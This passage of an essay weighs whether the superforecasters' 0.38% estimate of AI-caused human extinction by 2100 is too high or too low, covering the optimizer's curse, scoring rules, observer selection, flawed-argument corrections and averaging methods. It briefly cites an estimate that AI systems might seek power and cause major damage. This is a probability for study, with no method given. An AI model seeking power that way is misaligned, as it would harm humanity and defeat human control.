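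This explains the experts' high estimates better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters earned that title mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics, and only about eight of the 88 had attended an effective altruism meeting, a much smaller share than among the experts. If all eight gave high estimates, leaving them out would move the median four places down the ranking. The median fell to 0.225% when ten superforecasters skipped the later survey, so a shift of this size could matter, but it would probably change the estimate by a factor of about two, not a hundred.

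The tournament offers some evidence that people who worry more about a risk tend to exaggerate it. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. People may exaggerate more when no outcome will prove them wrong. This is a reason to distrust the highest forecasts, which don't include the 0.38% estimate.

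titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* that a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse could also inflate estimates. When estimates of several risks contain random errors, people who focus on the largest estimate tend to pick one that is too high. Suppose ten risks each have a true chance of 0.1%, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is 1%, so the largest estimate is almost certainly too high.

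The superforecasters ranked AI highest among extinction risks, at five times their figure for nuclear weapons. But the curse applies only when people single out a number because it is large, and most readers were interested in the AI estimate before they knew its rank. The curse is a better objection to someone who compared many estimates and chose to work on AI because its estimate was the highest.

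### Whether track records could expose inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect the inflation by checking forecasters' records. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

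The numbers are this large because the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores comes from luck on ordinary questions, such as whether an event with a 50% chance happens, which makes the tiny difference in skill hard to detect. If they answered the same questions, this luck would cancel out, because they give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1%.

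The calculation for the same questions is fairly simple. Call the 1% floor ε. When the true probability p is below ε, the better forecaster's expected advantage on the Brier score is (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, the advantage is ε³/3 per question. The variance of the difference between their scores is about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster is ahead after N questions, the total expected advantage has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

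N × ε³/3 = 1.645 × √(N × ε⁴/3)

This gives N = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000. For the logarithmic score, the average advantage and the variance are both about ε²/4, so N is about 108,000. If every true probability is below 1%, the forecasters disagree on every question, and both values of N fall by another factor of 100.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
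| Same questions, true probabilities from 0% to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The figures for shared questions are rough. They assume that the difference in scores follows a bell curve, but only four or five of the events with a true probability below 1% would happen in samples of this size, so the required samples are probably somewhat larger.

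Large exaggerations would be detectable sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If the 1% forecasts were accurate, there would be only a 5% chance of that. For forecasts of 0.38%, the same test takes about 790 events. That is far more than any existing tournament has asked about, but an organisation could do it. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

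A weaker version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds. The 790 events would have to be ones such as coups, floods or bank failures, and a forecaster who judges those well may still misjudge AI. They give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast, because the record is only about elections. We could therefore learn from a large test whether superforecasters inflate small probabilities in general, but not whether they inflate the one for AI.

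### Whether scoring rewards high answers

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that someone who is unsure of the risk should report the higher end of their range.

The score doesn't reward that. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. The forecaster's expected logarithmic scores for three possible answers are shown below. Scores closer to zero are better.

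| Answer | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.042 |
| 0.59% | −0.036 |
| 5% | −0.069 |

The best answer is the mean of the range. The highest answer scores worst because it incurs a small penalty in the very likely case that nothing happens. An answer of 0.59% is not inflated, because someone who faced a thousand independent situations like this one, and was right about the odds, would expect 5.9 disasters.

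Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, but suggest that the median of the forecaster's range may be closer to what people ordinarily call a true belief. In this example the median is 0.1%, which implies one disaster in a thousand situations instead of the 5.9 implied by the mean. So if superforecasters reported the level of risk that seemed most plausible to them instead of averaging over the levels they thought possible, their estimates were too low given their own beliefs.

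The logarithmic score didn't apply to the 0.38% estimate, because the tournament used reciprocal scoring for 2100. On sites that do use the logarithmic score, it pushes estimates of extinction down. A forecaster who cared only about points would say 0%, because if humanity died out, no forecaster would be alive to be penalized.

### What defenders of the forecasts reply

People who work in forecasting have replied that leaving out numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, and readers will disagree about what the word means. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to judge without some idea of how large the risk is and what affects it. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable.

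Defenders also point out that many useful forecasts lack an obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and to 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides, so a single estimate, updated with the evidence, was helpful.

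The Ukraine forecasts improved because new evidence kept arriving, such as reports of troop movements, and the question was soon settled. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 have neither advantage. The reply is a good defence of making forecasts, but it doesn't rebut the claim that these forecasts are inflated.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates first. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but it isn't evidence about whether 0.38% is too high or too low.

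### Failed predictions of doom

Many people have predicted the end of the world, or something close to it. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected it in October 1844. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Because these predictions have a poor record, some critics think that warnings about AI are probably exaggerated too, and that any estimate of extinction risk should start from a base rate of zero.

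The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case on his blog, Reflective Altruism, and in an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical. He argues that people have overestimated existential risks, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and that many estimates rest on very little evidence. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern moves from dangers that researchers understand fairly well to ones harder to study. If he is right, AI may rank high among existential risks partly because nobody can disprove estimates of its risk.

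But concern would also move in this direction if the harder dangers really were larger. Better evidence can also raise an estimate, as when the losses of two Space Shuttles showed that NASA management's estimate of the risk had been far too low. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad makes a separate argument about the value of reducing existential risk. If that argument is correct, governments might have less reason to spend money to prevent extinction, but the probability of extinction could still be 0.38%.

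A deeper problem with using failed predictions of extinction as evidence is that if one had come true, no one would be left to count it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how a similar problem undermined a safety argument in physics. Before an American particle collider started up in 2000, physicists argued that it was safe partly because natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or the stars that astronomers can see. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves in places that have survived, so they would see an intact planet even if such disasters were common.

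Survival can still be evidence of safety if we compare possible worlds. In a hypothetical group of 100 inhabited planets, 50 are safe and the other 50 each have a 90% chance of being destroyed every century. After a century, all 50 safe planets remain, along with about 5 of the dangerous ones. The survivors all have the same history of avoiding destruction, but about 91% of them live on safe planets. Philosophers disagree about whether people who know of only one humanity should reason as if they were random survivors.

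This dispute matters less for AI, because humanity's long survival is evidence about the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and disease, but no earlier generation faced advanced AI.

Survivor selection does not explain failed predictions of disasters that most people would survive. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have lived to record it, so the failure of Ehrlich's forecast is fair evidence that he was too pessimistic. The same reasoning applies to failed predictions of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

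However, famous prophets of doom usually claim to be nearly certain. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance sees a 99.62% chance that it won't happen. Another century without extinction would contradict the predictions of Miller's successors, but it is what the superforecasters expect.

### Splitting the estimate into arrival and danger

People who think 0.38% is too low often point out that superforecasters underpredicted AI progress on benchmarks. To find out how much difference that could make, we can split the estimate into two parts, assuming that only advanced AI could cause extinction:

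chance of AI extinction = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance of extinction if it does

Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave AGI about a 75% chance of arriving by 2100. If they had been certain it would arrive and had changed nothing else, their estimate would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.51%.

Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain just as little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The experts gave AGI an 87% chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction a 3% chance, which implies a 3.4% risk of extinction if AGI arrives. Their extinction estimate is roughly eight times the superforecasters'. Their greater confidence in AGI accounts for a factor of 1.16, and their higher estimate of the risk if AGI arrives accounts for a factor of 6.8. These figures are approximate because only five AI experts and about 30 superforecasters answered the question about AGI.

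Whether AGI arrives matters more under the stricter definition in the survey after the tournament, because the superforecasters gave that kind of AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Their median for AI extinction was 0.225%. Even if all of that risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, the risk given its arrival would be at most 0.225% ÷ 13%, or 1.7%. This treats the medians as one person's beliefs, but it suggests that the superforecasters would still be below the experts' 3% even if they were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070.

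When asked directly, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. This is about four times 0.225%, but Hadshar notes that the wording changed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and experts gave 6%, according to 80,000 Hours. Superforecasters and AI experts later gave the same numbers when told to assume AGI. Most respondents probably took the later question to be about AI, since it began by assuming AGI. But if they included nuclear war and pandemics, the assumption may have changed their estimates very little.

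Superforecasters thought AGI was 75% likely by 2100, so if 0.38% is too low by a factor of ten or more, most of the error must be in their estimate of how dangerous AGI would be. The error may come from the kind of AGI they had in mind. They gave only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100, so the typical superforecaster seems to have expected an AI that could match people intellectually without transforming the economy quickly. Someone who expects a far more powerful system has a reason to raise the estimate of danger, although the superforecasters still gave only a 1% chance of extinction when told to assume such rapid growth by 2070.

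Earlier arrival could also increase the danger by leaving more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. If AGI arrived in 2070 and brought a 1% chance of extinction over the next 30 years, the same annual risk starting in 2030 would add up to 2.3% by 2100. People would also have less time to learn how to control advanced AI. But systems that arrived early might be weaker and give people useful practice. Underpredicted benchmark scores are therefore some reason to raise the 0.38%, but a large increase would need a separate argument about danger.

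Splitting an estimate into more steps makes it more sensitive to small errors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimates Hadshar includes for comparison, gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build AI systems capable of strategic planning. He then gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build, and a 65% chance that some would seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%. Raising each probability by ten points would give 25%, and lowering each by ten points would give 6%.

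People who multiply the steps to a catastrophe can also miss other routes to it, as reactor analysts did, which makes their result too low. Some people who argue for a high risk list the ways humanity might survive and multiply the chances that each one fails. If they miss a way, their result is too high. For example, if there are four ways and each has a 60% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 13%. With a fifth way that has a 50% chance of failing, it would be 6.5%.

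### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A low estimate can also be too low because the argument behind it is mistaken. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance if the report's argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X means that the catastrophe happens, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

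Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious flaws in research are more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical research that estimated journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. One safety analysis for the American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk of a certain disaster was below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

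*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to courts judging dangerous experiments. It mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physicists made a mistake.

The effect on an estimate such as 0.1% is smaller but can still be important. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning leads to 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that the reasoning is sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. The same correction changes other estimates as follows.

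| Estimate if the reasoning is sound | Estimate after the correction |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.35% |
| 0.38% | 0.61% |
| 3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 86% |

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument raises tiny estimates enormously, hardly changes those near 5% and lowers high ones. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the correction works in both directions. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone should also allow for a flaw in their argument, which will make them less worried.

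Most of the increase from 0.1% to 0.35% comes from the assumption that the risk is 5% if the reasoning fails. If that figure were 0.5%, the corrected estimate would be only 0.12%. Ord and colleagues say that this is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and for AI there is little evidence to base it on. One option is to use the AI experts' 3%. A superforecaster who starts at 0.38% would then have to assign a 24% chance to their own reasoning being unsound for their corrected estimate to reach 1%.

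Finding a flaw in a safety case doesn't always raise the risk estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider's safety case and concluded that the annual risk was below one in a trillion, much lower than the original limit of two in a billion.

A forecaster may also have already allowed for mistakes in their reasoning. The superforecasters didn't calculate 0.38% from a model, and a person who feels unsure about an argument can give a higher number. If a forecaster's reasoning led to 0.14% and they then made the correction in the table, they would have reported about 0.38%. Correcting that number again would count the same doubt twice.

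This defence works much less well for the lowest answers. An estimate of one in a million has to cover the risk that remains if the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, the risk in that case can be at most one in 50,000, and it's hard to see what would justify such confidence. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero, which leaves no room for error. The argument from flawed reasoning is therefore a good reason to raise the lowest individual estimates, but a much weaker reason to raise the median.

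### The median and the mean

The 0.38% is a median, and the mean can be many times higher when most people give tiny probabilities and a few give large ones. If 90 out of 100 forecasters say 0.1% and 10 say 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%. The mean can't fall nearly as far below the median, because nobody can give a probability below zero.

The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from almost zero to 1%, according to AI as Normal Technology. In a group of 88, one answer of 50% would add 0.57 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the median answer.

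The tournament's estimate of AI extinction risk depends heavily on the choice of average. Among all participants who gave an answer above zero, the mean annual risk implied by their forecasts was 0.12%, while the median was 0.013%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, was 0.0055%. The mean was 22 times the geometric mean.

Whether the median or the mean of several estimates is better depends on why people disagree. Suppose nine engineers say that a bridge has a 0.1% chance of collapsing this year, and a tenth says 20%. If the tenth engineer put the decimal point in the wrong place, the median of 0.1% is right and the mean of 2.1% is far too high. If each engineer relies on a different theory about the bridge, and all ten theories are equally likely to be correct, the mean is right. If the tenth engineer is the only one who has seen a crack, even the mean is too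 low.

The tournament probably had some of the first two problems. Participants complained about careless answers, which is a reason to use the median. But people on both sides kept their views after months of argument, and many of their disagreements seemed to come from different worldviews. Someone who can't tell which worldview is correct should give each some weight, but the median can give the minority's almost none. The median would stay at 0.38% even if every superforecaster in the top quarter raised their answer to 50%.

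It is less likely that a few superforecasters had evidence the others hadn't seen, because the teams read each other's arguments.

The geometric mean is a poor alternative for combining estimates of extinction risk. It keeps a few high answers from dominating, but a few extremely low ones can drag it down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. For practical purposes, a forecaster who says one in a trillion instead of one in a million has barely changed their view. Yet that change lowers the geometric mean by the same factor as another forecaster's move from one in a million to 100% would raise it.

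The median best describes what a typical superforecaster believed. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction has more reason to use the mean if it can't tell which superforecasters are right, provided someone has first checked whether the highest estimates were backed by serious arguments.
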